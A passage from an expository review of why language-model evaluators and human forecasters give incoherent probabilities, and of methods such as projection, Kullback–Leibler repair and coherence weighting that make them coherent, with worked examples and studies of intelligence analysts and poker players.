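Imannezhad and colleagues think an early quantum-probability model describes GPT-5 better. In that model, judging one event changes the state from which the judge considers the next. If the judge starts with the more likely event, it can rate "A and B" as more probable than the less likely event, but never as more probable than both. Almost all of GPT-5's errors were of this kind. However, the researchers warn that their main evidence for the model, a close correlation between GPT-5's "and" and "or" errors, may be an artefact of how few errors it made. The model also doesn't identify anything in GPT-5 that would produce this pattern.

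### Judging descriptions instead of events

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a support s, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

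A general description brings less to mind than a list of the cases it covers. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged death by murder more probable when the question split it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance.

Suppose "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong" each have a support of 2. "Not correct" covers the last two labels without naming them, so its support might be 3 instead of 4. "Correct" then gets a probability of 2/5 = 0.40 and "not correct" gets 0.60, which sum to 1. The same calculation gives each of the other two labels 0.40, so the probabilities of the three labels sum to 1.20. Replacing "not correct" with "partly correct or wrong" might raise its support to 3.5 and its probability to 3.5/5.5 = 0.64.

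So the theory makes three predictions, and Li and colleagues' data bear on all of them:

- Three separately judged labels should sum to more than 1. They did for Jev, but Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to less than 1 on 132 of 160 items.
- A statement and its negation should sum to about 1. Jev came fairly close and Qwen did not.
- "Either Y or Z" should get a higher probability than "not X". It got a lower one from both systems, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

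The third result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Every question began with a paragraph that named all three labels, so a reader had little to overlook in "not X". The prediction doesn't always hold for people either. Zhu and colleagues point out that naming unlikely examples can lower a probability judgment, and they suggest that the examples influence which cases people sample.

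Costello and Watts object that support theory assumes the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, while this follows from their noise model. Both accounts correctly predict that Jev's probabilities for three labels sum to more than 1, but neither predicts the smaller excess for a statement and its negation. Support theory does at least allow two wordings of one event to get different probabilities, but it gets the direction of the difference wrong.

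### The word "not" and the readout

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) argue, partly with a proof, that language models are bound to mishandle negation. In the proof, a language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the strings it might write. The probabilities of "It is raining" and "It is not raining" must then add up to less than 1 if any other string has some chance of appearing, even though one of the two sentences is true.

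The proof hardly applies to an evaluator's probabilities. A first-token readout compares only "yes" with "no", so their probabilities always sum to 1 within a question. The gaps in the coherence tests arise between two questions, and the proof does not constrain how the answers to separate prompts relate.

Asher and Bhar's explanation of how the errors arise is more relevant. A model treats "not" as one more word to blend into its representation of the sentence, whereas logic requires an operation that turns a probability p into 1 − p. If the word were lost entirely, the model would give a statement and its negation the same probability. Two answers of 0.3 would then sum to 0.6, and two of 0.8 to 1.6, when the sum should be 1.

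Some of Qwen's first-token answers look like this, such as its low averages for both "the label is entailment" and "the label is not entailment". But it underrated "either Y or Z", which contains no "not", even more than "not X". It apparently struggles mainly with statements that cover every label but one, however they are phrased. The label "affirmative" was an exception, since the negated wording did worse there.

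Negation did matter when Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers. Its average was only 0.009 too high for plain statements but 0.046 too high for negated ones. So with the same model and the same items, changing the readout changed where the errors occurred and reversed their direction. At least part of the incoherence must therefore arise between the model's assessment of an item and the number the experimenter records.

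The first-token readout may be partly at fault because it ignores probability on words other than "yes" and "no". This hardly affected the negation gap. Those two words usually received about 97% of the probability, and dropping answers where they received less than 80% left Qwen's gap at 0.29. It mattered more for the "either Y or Z" questions, where nearly 30% of answers fell below that level. Excluding them reduced the mean gap between those questions and the plain statements from 0.343 to 0.278, which is still large. A fixed bias toward "no" doesn't explain the pattern either, because Qwen's shortfall was more than twice as large for "either Y or Z" as for plain statements.

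### Training on authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy identifies the training objective as another cause. Language models first learn by predicting text, and the objective rewards them for giving a high probability to whatever comes next. Dragonevskiy proves that a model can do this perfectly and still give the same claim two different probabilities.

Suppose two authors write equal shares of the training text. The first always asserts a claim and the second always denies it, so each is consistent. The first uses a formal style 70% of the time and a casual style 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. The difference between these rates, 0.4, is the correlation ρ between style and author.

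By Bayes' rule, a formal passage has a 0.7 chance of coming from the first author and a casual one has a 0.3 chance. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in a casual one. In general, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2.

A bettor can sell one share of the claim at the formal price of 0.70 and buy one at the casual price of 0.30. The bettor keeps the 0.40 difference whether or not the claim is true, because the payments on the two shares cancel if it is true and neither share pays if it is false. The total stake is 2, so the arbitrage profit is 0.20 per unit staked, which is also how far each answer would have to move to reach 0.5.

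The predictor is coherent within each style. It gives the claim 0.7 and its denial 0.3 in formal text, and the reverse in casual text. The conflict appears only across styles, which the objective never compares, so more data or a larger model would only bring the predictor closer to these probabilities.

Dragonevskiy accepts that these answers can be coherent as a description of the training text, where style is evidence about who wrote a passage and probabilities based on different evidence may differ. But this no longer holds, Dragonevskiy argues, once people use the model. A user who types a question casually is not one of the two authors, and the user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the problem as a mismatch between training, which rewards imitating authors, and users, who need one answer per claim.

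The reply is convincing for an evaluator, because an engineer who rewrites a rubric question in plainer English learns nothing new about the answer being graded. But the theorem describes a perfect text predictor, and companies train their models further before release, which could narrow or widen the gap.

The theorem may apply to negation as well as style. If people who write "it is not the case that" tend to hold different views from people who state things plainly, then negating a question also changes its context. A model could then assign 0.7 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation, for a sum of 1.4. No one has tested whether this explains any of the measured negation gaps.

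Dragonevskiy's measurements are compatible with the theorem. Four small models judged the same claims as Russian yes/no questions and as English true/false questions, and betting on the differences yielded average profits of 0.02 to 0.15. Dragonevskiy noticed the match only afterwards and doesn't count it as a test. The 7-billion-parameter model's results suggest another cause. It was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median profit, out of a maximum of 0.5, was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on questions about which of two rivers is longer. Authors seldom disagree about such things. The model probably didn't know the answers, so the format of the question could determine its probability.

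### Which errors does averaging remove?

Averaging repeated answers to one question removes only the random part of the error. The other explanations predict errors that remain after averaging, including the noise model, in which random mistakes bias the average answer. Averaging five reports from a sampler with N = 5 leaves the three-label sum at 1.14 on average. If the judge instead drew 25 samples for a single report, the sum would fall to 28/27, or 1.04, because the prior would be applied once to all 25 samples instead of once to every five.

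Averaging over different wordings can remove errors that remain when the same wording is repeated. In the example of the two authors, asking in both styles and averaging gives 0.5 for the claim and 0.5 for its denial. This works only if every related question is asked in the same mix of styles. It would not remove a bias toward 0.5 that affects all wordings alike, or a readout error that is always in the same direction.

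This distinction matters for Potash's results because Potash counts variation between wordings as noise. A model whose answer depends on style, as in Dragonevskiy's theorem, would appear noisy on this measure even if it always gave the same answer to a given wording. Potash found that some frontier models have mostly this kind of variation, while others have gaps that persist in every wording. Repeating a question in the same words may achieve nothing for the first group, but rewording it should help. Neither will be enough for models with persistent gaps.

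## How can incoherent probabilities be made coherent?

Coherentization replaces the stated probabilities with nearby coherent ones. This removes contradictions that remain after repeated answers are averaged. Most of the methods come from research on combining the judgments of human forecasters. Every method needs a list of related events, the logical relations between them and a definition of "nearby", but not the correct answers.

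### Labels of which exactly one applies

The simplest way to make probabilities over a partition coherent is to divide each one by their sum. For example, an evaluator's probabilities of 0.55 for "correct", 0.40 for "partly correct" and 0.25 for "wrong" sum to 1.20. Dividing by 1.20 gives 0.458, 0.333 and 0.208.

Projection instead finds the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared change. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) shows that, for a partition, this means adding the same amount to every probability. With m labels, the amount is (1 − sum)/m, which here is −0.20/3 ≈ −0.067. The result is 0.483, 0.333 and 0.183.

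Division preserves the ratio between two probabilities, so "correct" is still 2.2 times as probable as "wrong". Projection preserves the difference between them, so the probability of "correct" is still 0.30 higher. Both methods lower the probability of "correct" to below 0.5, so a pipeline with an acceptance threshold of 0.5 would now reject this answer.

The choice between division and projection matters more when the probabilities sum to much less than 1. In Pettigrew's example, an epidemiologist gives a probability of 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. Division gives 0.83 and 0.17, while projection gives the more cautious 0.70 and 0.30. When the sum is above 1, division gives the more cautious probabilities.

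Subtracting the same amount from every probability can push a small one below zero. Suppose an evaluator gives three labels 0.90, 0.35 and 0.01. Taking 0.087 from each would leave the last at −0.077. Projection, which finds the closest coherent set, instead sets that label to zero and takes 0.125 from each of the others, giving 0.775, 0.225 and 0. Dividing each probability by the total, 1.26, gives 0.714, 0.278 and 0.008. If the third label stands for a rare but severe failure, projection removes the warning, while division keeps a small probability for it.

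### Many events and many judges

Projection can repair a nested pair, but division can't, because the two probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. Projection changes the earlier pair, "contains an error" at 0.30 and "contains a numerical error" at 0.40, to 0.35 each. If the narrower claim is already no more probable than the broader one, projection leaves both probabilities unchanged.

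Projection replaces the stated probabilities with the closest coherent ones, which often lie at the edge of what the rules of probability allow. Here, the repaired pair implies no chance that the answer contains only other kinds of error, which an evaluator would be unlikely to say if asked.

In 2006 Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi extended projection to any number of events and judges, under the name "coherent approximation principle". Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, state it as an optimization problem. Let qₖᵢ be the probability that judge k gives event i, and let M be the matrix of events and outcomes used to calculate the arbitrage profit. The problem is to

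minimize over π: Σₖ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qₖᵢ)², where p = Mπ, every πⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ πⱼ = 1.

The inner sum covers only the events that judge k assessed. The solver finds a probability distribution π over the outcomes and outputs p, one coherent probability for each event. The problem is a quadratic program (it minimizes a sum of squares under linear constraints), and standard software solves small ones quickly.

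If several judges assess the same event, the program in effect uses their average, weighted by the number of judges. Suppose one judge gives "contains an error" a probability of 0.30, and three others give "contains a numerical error" an average of 0.40. Both probabilities become (0.30 + 3 × 0.40)/4 = 0.375, which is closer to the three judges' average because it has more weight.

The quadratic program doesn't require every judge to answer the same questions. Plain averaging does, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out, and it also requires each judge to be coherent. Predd and colleagues give an example with three coherent judges. The first gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.20. The second gives A 0.60 and "A and B" 0.40. The third gives both B and "A and B" zero. The averages are 0.675 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for "A and B", which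 is incoherent because "A and B" can't be more probable than B. The quadratic program keeps A at 0.675 and changes both B and "A and B" to 0.15.

The principle also has a statistical justification. Suppose each stated probability is a coherent one plus a random error, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and of the same typical size σ. The likelihood of the judges' answers is then proportional to

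exp(−Σₖ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qₖᵢ)² / 2σ²).

This is largest when the sum of squares is smallest, so the program returns the coherent probabilities that make the stated answers most likely.

Language models don't fit these assumptions well. Jev's contradictions, for example, were largest near 0.5, and for each form of question, its errors tended to go in one direction. Projection treats such a bias as noise. *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* adds a correction for psychological bias in people's estimates. An engineer could correct a model's known bias in the same way before projecting.

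Conditional probabilities are harder to include. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) notes that they make the constraints nonlinear, because the rules multiply two unknown probabilities together. In the earlier example of a news source, the model's answers of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.40 imply a probability of 0.75 for a claim, but the model gives 0.60 when asked directly. The closest coherent answers are about 0.66, 0.84, 0.37 and 0.68, but finding them takes a numerical search, which in larger problems can return a set that isn't the closest. Asking for P(A and B) instead of P(A | B) keeps the constraints linear.

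### Repairing large sets of events

The full program needs a variable for every outcome, which makes it impractical for large sets of questions. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a randomized search, which still took hours on a panel of moderate size. Predd and colleagues replaced the single large problem with many small ones:

1. Choose small groups of logically related events, such as A, B and "A and B".
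2. Project the probabilities in the first group onto the coherent set for that group alone, leaving every other probability unchanged.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups in turn, always starting from the latest probabilities.
4. Repeat the whole pass until the probabilities stop changing.

The method converged within ten passes on each of five sets of human forecasts, using groups of at most three events. No pass can make the Brier score worse. The largest set contained 1,598 stock forecasts by 47 business students, and the method needed about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer.

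This faster method can leave the full set of probabilities incoherent. In the earlier example, three errors each have probability 0.5 and every pair of errors has probability 0. The probabilities for any two errors and their combination are coherent, so the method changes nothing. The full program would lower each error's probability to 0.417 and raise each pair's to 0.083.

The method can also miss the coherent solution closest to the evaluator's stated answers. Predd and colleagues guarantee that it finds the closest solution only if every constraint is an equation, and a nested pair adds an inequality. Suppose an evaluator gives "contains a numerical error" 0.40, "contains an error" 0.30 and "contains no error" 0.40. Repairing the nested pair first moves the first two probabilities to 0.35. Repairing the complements then gives "contains an error" 0.475 and "contains no error" 0.525, and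 the method stops because all the rules hold. If it repairs the complements first, they become 0.45 and 0.55, and "contains a numerical error" can stay at 0.40. This second solution is closer to the stated answers, so the order of repairs affects the result. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm avoids this problem by undoing a group's previous correction before repairing that group again.

Larger groups make the probabilities more coherent but take longer to compute. The method is plain averaging when each group has one event, and it becomes the full program when a single group contains all the events. The full program is practical for a short list of labels, so the shortcut of using smaller groups is more useful for checking a long document with hundreds of linked claims.

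### Giving coherent judges more weight

A judge's incoherence may also indicate how far to trust that judge. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* therefore uses related questions first to adjust each forecaster's answers and then to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

Collins and colleagues measure a judge's incoherence as the straight-line distance between the stated probabilities q and the repaired ones p:

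ι = √(Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²).

They compare three formulas that turn this distance into a weight ω. In each, the setting β controls how much more weight coherent judges get, and β = 0 gives every judge the same weight.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exponential | ω = exp(−βι) |
| Relative to the least coherent judge | ω = ((max ι − ι) / max ι)^β |
| Rank, with the most coherent judge first | ω = (1 / rank)^β |

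The exponential rule comes from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), which combined nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 judges gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The second rule comes from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting*, and the third from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*.

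The combined probability of an event is the weighted average of the judges' repaired probabilities, Σₖ ωₖpₖ / Σₖ ωₖ. Suppose two evaluators judge the same answer:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | ι |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator, stated | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| First evaluator, repaired | 0.483 | 0.333 | 0.183 | |
| Second evaluator, stated | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.017 |
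| Second evaluator, repaired | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Equal weights | 0.397 | 0.372 | 0.232 | |
| Exponential weights, β = 10 | 0.357 | 0.389 | 0.254 | |

With β = 10, the exponential weights are 0.32 and 0.84, so the second evaluator gets 73% of the weight in the average. The most probable label changes from "correct" to "partly correct". With β = 1, the two evaluators would count almost equally, and with β = 100, the first would hardly count.

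With only two evaluators, the weights under the other rules don't depend on how much the evaluators differ in coherence. The second rule always gives the least coherent evaluator a weight of zero, so it discards one of the two. The rank rule with β = 1 gives the more coherent evaluator two thirds of the weight.

All three rules give weight to coherence even when it doesn't come from knowledge. They give the highest possible weight to an evaluator that always assigns 1/3 to every label, and to one that is always certain of a single label. An engineer who uses these weights should first check that each evaluator's answers vary with the item and aren't all extreme.

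A distance based on a few answers about one case is also noisy. Collins and colleagues therefore try a second version of the weight, which uses the judge's average incoherence on all the other questions. This version treats incoherence as a lasting trait of the judge, while the first treats it as a sign that the judge is unsure about the case at hand.

### Repair with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

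Hess and Levine keep the constraints of the quadratic program but replace the squared change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a partition, their method shifts the log-odds of every probability by the same amount. It turns 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 into 0.474, 0.329 and 0.197.

Pettigrew studies another version of this divergence. Under that version, the closest coherent set for a partition is found by dividing each probability by their sum. The results differ because Hess and Levine count the surprise when an event doesn't happen as well as when it does. A pipeline described as minimizing "Kullback–Leibler divergence" could therefore be using either method.

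The table shows an example with five linked events. The stated probabilities and the two Kullback–Leibler repairs come from Hess and Levine. Their example is abstract, so the table names the events after two kinds of error.

| Event | Stated | Projection | Kullback–Leibler | Swapped Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Citation error | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
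| Both | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Only a numerical error | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Only a citation error | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The main conflict is that a numerical error has probability 0.99, while the probabilities of the two ways of having one add up to only 0.50. The Kullback–Leibler repair keeps the 0.99 relatively high and changes most of the other answers more, because this measure heavily penalizes moving away from a near-certain answer. That makes sense if extreme answers are especially reliable, but it is risky for a model such as Qwen3.8-27B, which mostly wrote 0.95 or 0.05, because those round numbers would have the most influence on the repaired probabilities.

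Hess and Levine recommend the ordinary version for a single forecaster whose probabilities will be scored logarithmically. The swapped version suits frequencies, so it would fit the share of "yes" answers when someone asks a model the same yes/no question many times. In that case, it weights each question by the number of times it was asked.

The ordinary version can't repair probabilities of 1 for both a statement and its negation, because every coherent pair is infinitely far from that pair. Projection changes both probabilities to 0.5.

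### Should repair come before or after averaging?

With several judges, one can repair each judge's answers and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the two orders agree. For a partition, they agree if one averages in the ordinary way and repairs by projection, because adding a constant to each probability has the same effect before and after averaging. (This assumes that no probability has to stop at zero.)

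Repairing incoherent probabilities by dividing each by their sum can give different results depending on whether it is done before or after averaging across people. In Pettigrew's example, one epidemiologist gives the pandemic a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.1, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The first has a weight of 0.4 in the average and the second 0.6. Division gives the pandemic 0.483 if it is done before averaging and 0.444 if it is done after. Projection gives 0.46 in either order.

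Dividing by the sum does work with geometric pooling, which multiplies the judges' probabilities, each raised to the power of that judge's weight, and then divides by the sum. The pandemic gets 0.496 whether the probabilities are made coherent before or after pooling. But Pettigrew finds that geometric pooling has problems when the events judged are not a partition (a set of events of which exactly one must happen). Suppose two coherent experts give three exclusive events 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. Pooling with equal weights gives the first two events a combined probability of 0.743. If the experts also state a probability for "either of the first two", the matching one-step method gives 0.728, although the extra answers add no information. Ordinary averaging gives 0.70 both times, which Pettigrew counts in favour of averaging and projection.

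Pettigrew argues that if averaging before repair gives a different result from repairing before averaging, and we have no reason to prefer one order, we can't justify acting on either result. For a noisy evaluator, there is a reason to average first. Repairing each run first changes only the runs that happen to be incoherent, which widens the average gap between the answers. Suppose an evaluator's probabilities for "contains an error" and "contains a numerical error" are 0.37 and 0.41 on one run and 0.47 and 0.35 on the next. The first run is incoherent because every numerical error is an error. The averages, 0.42 and 0.38, are coherent and need no repair. Repairing each run first changes the first pair to 0.39 and 0.39 and leaves the second alone, so the averages become 0.43 and 0.37.

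So when the rules include inequalities, even projection can give different results depending on whether the answers are averaged before or after it. The coherent approximation principle always gives the same result as averaging first if every judge answers the same questions. Coherence weighting requires repairing each judge's answers separately to measure their distance from coherence, but an engineer can still average a model's repeated answers first.

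### Choices to make when the judge is a model

A repair can correct only the errors that make the probabilities for the chosen questions inconsistent with each other. Jev's average probabilities for "the label is X" (0.380) and "the label is either Y or Z" (0.624) nearly sum to 1, so projecting the pair changes them only to 0.378 and 0.622. Projecting the questions about all three labels together also makes the three labels' probabilities sum to 1, which brings the averages to 0.333 and 0.667.

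Hess and Levine also suggest using several events and wordings earlier in the process, to train probes. These are small classifiers that estimate a probability from a model's internal activity. Training would penalize incoherence between the probes' estimates. It would also penalize indecision, because a probe could otherwise be coherent by always outputting 0.5.

Asking a question in more wordings gives that form of the question more influence on the projected probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives "correct" a probability of 0.55 and "not correct" 0.60. Projection sets "correct" to 0.475. If the evaluator answers 0.60 to three wordings of "not correct", and each counts as a separate answer, "correct" falls to 0.44. Hess and Levine discuss a similar problem with experts who state the obvious consequences of what they have already said. Part of their solution is to give each expert the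 same total weight, however many statements the expert makes. Each form of question can be given the same total weight in the same way, however many wordings it has.

Equal weights aren't always best. Under the maximum likelihood reading, each form should be weighted in proportion to one over the variance of its error, so forms with smaller errors get more weight. Jev's answers to "the label is not X" had almost no average bias, which is one reason to trust them more than its answers to plain statements. But errors on individual items can still be large when the average bias is small, and measuring them requires labelled cases.

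Projection treats every relation as certain. It can also use outside facts, since *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* allows fixed constraints. For example, if a program has confirmed that an answer contains no citations, an engineer can fix the probability of "contains a citation error" at zero and let projection adjust the other probabilities.

If a logical relation may not hold, one can average the repaired and stated probabilities, weighting the repaired ones by the probability that it does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rubric counts every numerical error as an error. Stated probabilities of 0.30 for an error and 0.40 for a numerical error, both repaired to 0.35, then become 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.34 and 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.36. These still break the rule slightly, which is appropriate because the rule may not apply.

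**Relations that a model extracted.** When the questions come from free text, another model may have to work out how they relate, and its mistakes can make good probabilities worse. For example, it might wrongly decide that every wrong date is a numerical error, although the rubric counts dates separately. If an evaluator sensibly gave "wrong date" 0.80 and "numerical error" 0.10, the correction would change both to 0.45.

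A large gap can therefore mean that the relation is wrong rather than the probabilities, especially if the evaluator is usually coherent. An engineer should check the relations behind the largest gaps before repairing them, because minimizing squared distance changes those probabilities the most. Paleka and colleagues screened relations with a second model call, but a call to the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. Where possible, building the questions from a fixed template is safer, as Andrews and Sarkar did with ranges of stock returns, because the relations then follow from the definitions.

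## Why should coherence improve accuracy, and did it for human forecasters?

Moving incoherent probabilities to the closest coherent ones lowers their Brier score whatever the outcome. This is a theorem, so it applies to both people and models, however good or bad their judgment. But the improvement can be tiny, and the theorem doesn't justify coherence weighting, which gives more weight to more coherent forecasters. Justifying that requires evidence, most of which comes from experiments with people.

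### A proof for the Brier score

De Finetti first studied the link between coherence and squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended it to a broad class of scores in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. For the Brier score, the proof uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem.

Let q be the stated probabilities and p the closest coherent ones. Let v be the outcome, written as a 1 for each event that occurs and a 0 for each that doesn't. The Brier score of q, summed over the events, is the squared distance between q and v, or |v − q|².

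1. The outcome v lies in the coherent set, because someone who was certain of exactly that outcome would state those 1s and 0s.
2. A weighted average of two coherent forecasts is also coherent, so the whole straight line from p to v lies in the coherent set.
3. No point on that line is closer to q than p is. The line must therefore leave p at an angle of at least 90° to the direction of q, since at a sharper angle the first small step would lead closer to q.
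4. In the triangle formed by q, p and v, the angle at p is then at least 90°, which gives

|v − q|² ≥ |v − p|² + |p − q|².

The third step can also be done with algebra. The point a fraction ε of the way from p to v has a squared distance from q of |p − q|² + 2ε(p − q)·(v − p) + ε²|v − p|². If (p − q)·(v − p) were negative, this squared distance would be less than |p − q|² for a small enough ε, which is impossible because p is the closest point to q. The product is therefore zero or positive, and expanding |v − q|² as |(v − p) + (p − q)|² gives the inequality.

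So projection lowers the Brier score by at least the squared distance between the stated and repaired probabilities, whichever outcome occurs. The table shows this for the evaluator that assigns 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25 to three mutually exclusive labels, and for the one that assigns 0.30 to "contains an error" but 0.40 to "contains a numerical error".

| What is true | Score as stated | Score after projection | Gain |
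|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.425 | 0.412 | 0.013 |
| "Partly correct" | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.013 |
| "Wrong" | 1.025 | 1.012 | 0.013 |
| No error | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Only a non-numerical error | 0.650 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| A numerical error | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.005 |

The gain for the three labels is always the same because all the coherent forecasts lie in one plane, so the angle at p is exactly 90°. For the nested pair, the gain is much larger if the answer has only a non-numerical error, because the evaluator had rated a numerical error as more probable than an error of any kind, and that ranking reduces accuracy most in this outcome.

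If a forecast is coherent, by contrast, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome. A coherent forecast comes from some probability distribution, and under that distribution its expected Brier score is better than any other forecast's. A forecast that scored at least as well in every outcome would have an expected score at least as good, which is impossible.

Predd and colleagues prove both halves for every continuous score under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating their true belief. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that are not simple sums over events.

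Each of these scores has its own measure of distance, and the guarantee applies to the coherent forecast that is closest under that measure. For the logarithmic score, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the form that Hess and Levine recommend for a single forecaster. Repairing a forecast under a different measure can make its score worse. For example, Euclidean projection changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.01 for three labels to 0.775, 0.225 and 0. If the third label is true, the Brier score still improves, but the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite.

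Dividing by the sum is not guaranteed to improve the Brier score either. For the three labels, it worsens the score from 0.425 to 0.448 if "correct" is true. If "wrong" is true, it improves the score from 1.025 to 0.948, a much bigger gain than projection gives.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only to the total score, so the error on a single event can increase. If the answer is correct, projection lowers the probability of the true label from 0.55 to 0.483 and raises the squared error on that label from 0.203 to 0.267. The total improves only because the combined error on the other two labels falls by slightly more. With a threshold of 0.5, projection makes the pipeline reject a correct answer.

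An engineer who cares mainly about one label can give it more weight. The theorem allows a different scoring rule for each event, so errors about "correct" could count ten times as much as errors about the other two labels. Projection with the same weights gives 0.540, 0.305 and 0.155, which keeps "correct" above the threshold. The guarantee then applies to the weighted score, and the probability of "correct" still moves in the wrong direction if that label is true.

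The gain is small when the incoherence is small. If the sum of the probabilities of m exclusive labels differs from 1 by g, and projection doesn't push any of them below zero, the gain is g²/m, so halving g cuts the gain to a quarter. For three labels whose probabilities sum to 1.14, as Jev's do on average, the gain is 0.0065 on a score that can reach about 2.

The proof also fails if the assumed logical relation is wrong, because the true outcome may then lie outside the set assumed to be coherent. In the earlier example of a rubric that counts dates separately, a mistaken repair moved "wrong date" from 0.80 and "numerical error" from 0.10 to 0.45 each. If the answer has a wrong date and no numerical error, the score worsens from 0.05 to 0.505.

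The theorem guarantees only that a forecaster's own probabilities will score better after the repair than before it. A coherent forecaster can still score far worse than a different forecaster who is incoherent.

The theorem doesn't cover mean absolute error, the average gap between a stated probability and the truth, which many studies of people use to measure accuracy. Predd and colleagues point out that this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 0.60 chance expects an absolute error of 0.48 if they report 0.60, but 0.47 if they report 0.65. Repairing incoherent probabilities can even increase the absolute error. Suppose three labels get probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first is true. Projection raises these probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The Brier score improves from 0.57 to 0.54, but the total absolute error rises from 1.1 to 1.2.

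### Repair and averaging with intelligence analysts

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested repair on probability estimates from 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a person from a fictional region with four tribes and estimated the probability that the person belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which of the features the person had. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

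The analysts' four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the sum averaged 1.54 among analysts who worked in their own way and 1.77 among those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence. When the same analysts judged whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities summed to nearly 1, a contrast that support theory predicts.

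| | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' stated probabilities | 0.23 |
| After projection | 0.15 |
| After dividing by the sum instead | 0.13 |
| After projection and averaging all 50 analysts | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers after projection | 0.21 |

Projection cut the analysts' error by 35%, and projection followed by averaging cut it by 61%. Projection corrected an error that averaging could not, because averaging leaves the four probabilities summing to about 1.65, while the correct probabilities sum to 1. Averaging alone must therefore leave a mean error of at least 0.65/4, or about 0.16, per tribe.

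But the improvement from projection is little evidence of what the analysts knew, since projecting random numbers reduced their error by about the same proportion. Projection in effect adds the information that the four probabilities must sum to 1, which helps even a forecaster who knows nothing else. Answering 0.25 for every tribe would have given an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's error after projection.

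The analysts as a group had some relevant knowledge. Projecting and averaging enough random numbers gives 0.25 for each tribe, so their error can't fall much below 0.135, but the 50 analysts' error fell to 0.09. Larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

Giving coherent analysts more weight produced slightly worse results than weighting all analysts equally. Dividing by the sum worked better than projection here, but Mandel and colleagues caution that the comparison relies on a single set of four correct answers. Making the probabilities coherent also removed nearly all of the small difference in accuracy between the two groups of analysts, because the group that used the taught technique had been less coherent.

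### Are coherent people more accurate?

Coherence weighting can help only if people whose probabilities are consistent with each other also tend to be accurate. Several earlier studies had found no such link. In one, 125 professional economists judged the risks of prostate cancer, and the correlation between their coherence and accuracy was −0.06.

Perfectly accurate probabilities are also coherent, so if we measure coherence and accuracy on the same answers, careless responses can lower both and create a correlation from which we learn nothing about the person. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* by measuring coherence on one group of questions and accuracy on another.

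Some questions were about the "flop" in Texas hold'em poker, three cards that the dealer turns face up for all players to use. For example, participants estimated how often in 1,000 deals the three cards would be of one suit, two suits or three suits. Exactly one of these must happen in each deal, so the three estimates should sum to 1,000. There were three such groups of questions about cards and three matching groups about coloured balls in an urn. Participants had 60 seconds per question, which left little time to calculate or look up the answer.

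With six groups of questions, one can compare coherence on one group with accuracy on another in 30 ways.

| | Participants | Significantly positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People who had never played poker | 45 | 25 |
| Occasional players | 37 | 16 |
| Members of a forum for professional players | 186 | 27 |

None of the correlations was significantly negative, and the average correlation was clearly positive in each group. The 30 comparisons share participants and questions, so they aren't independent evidence.

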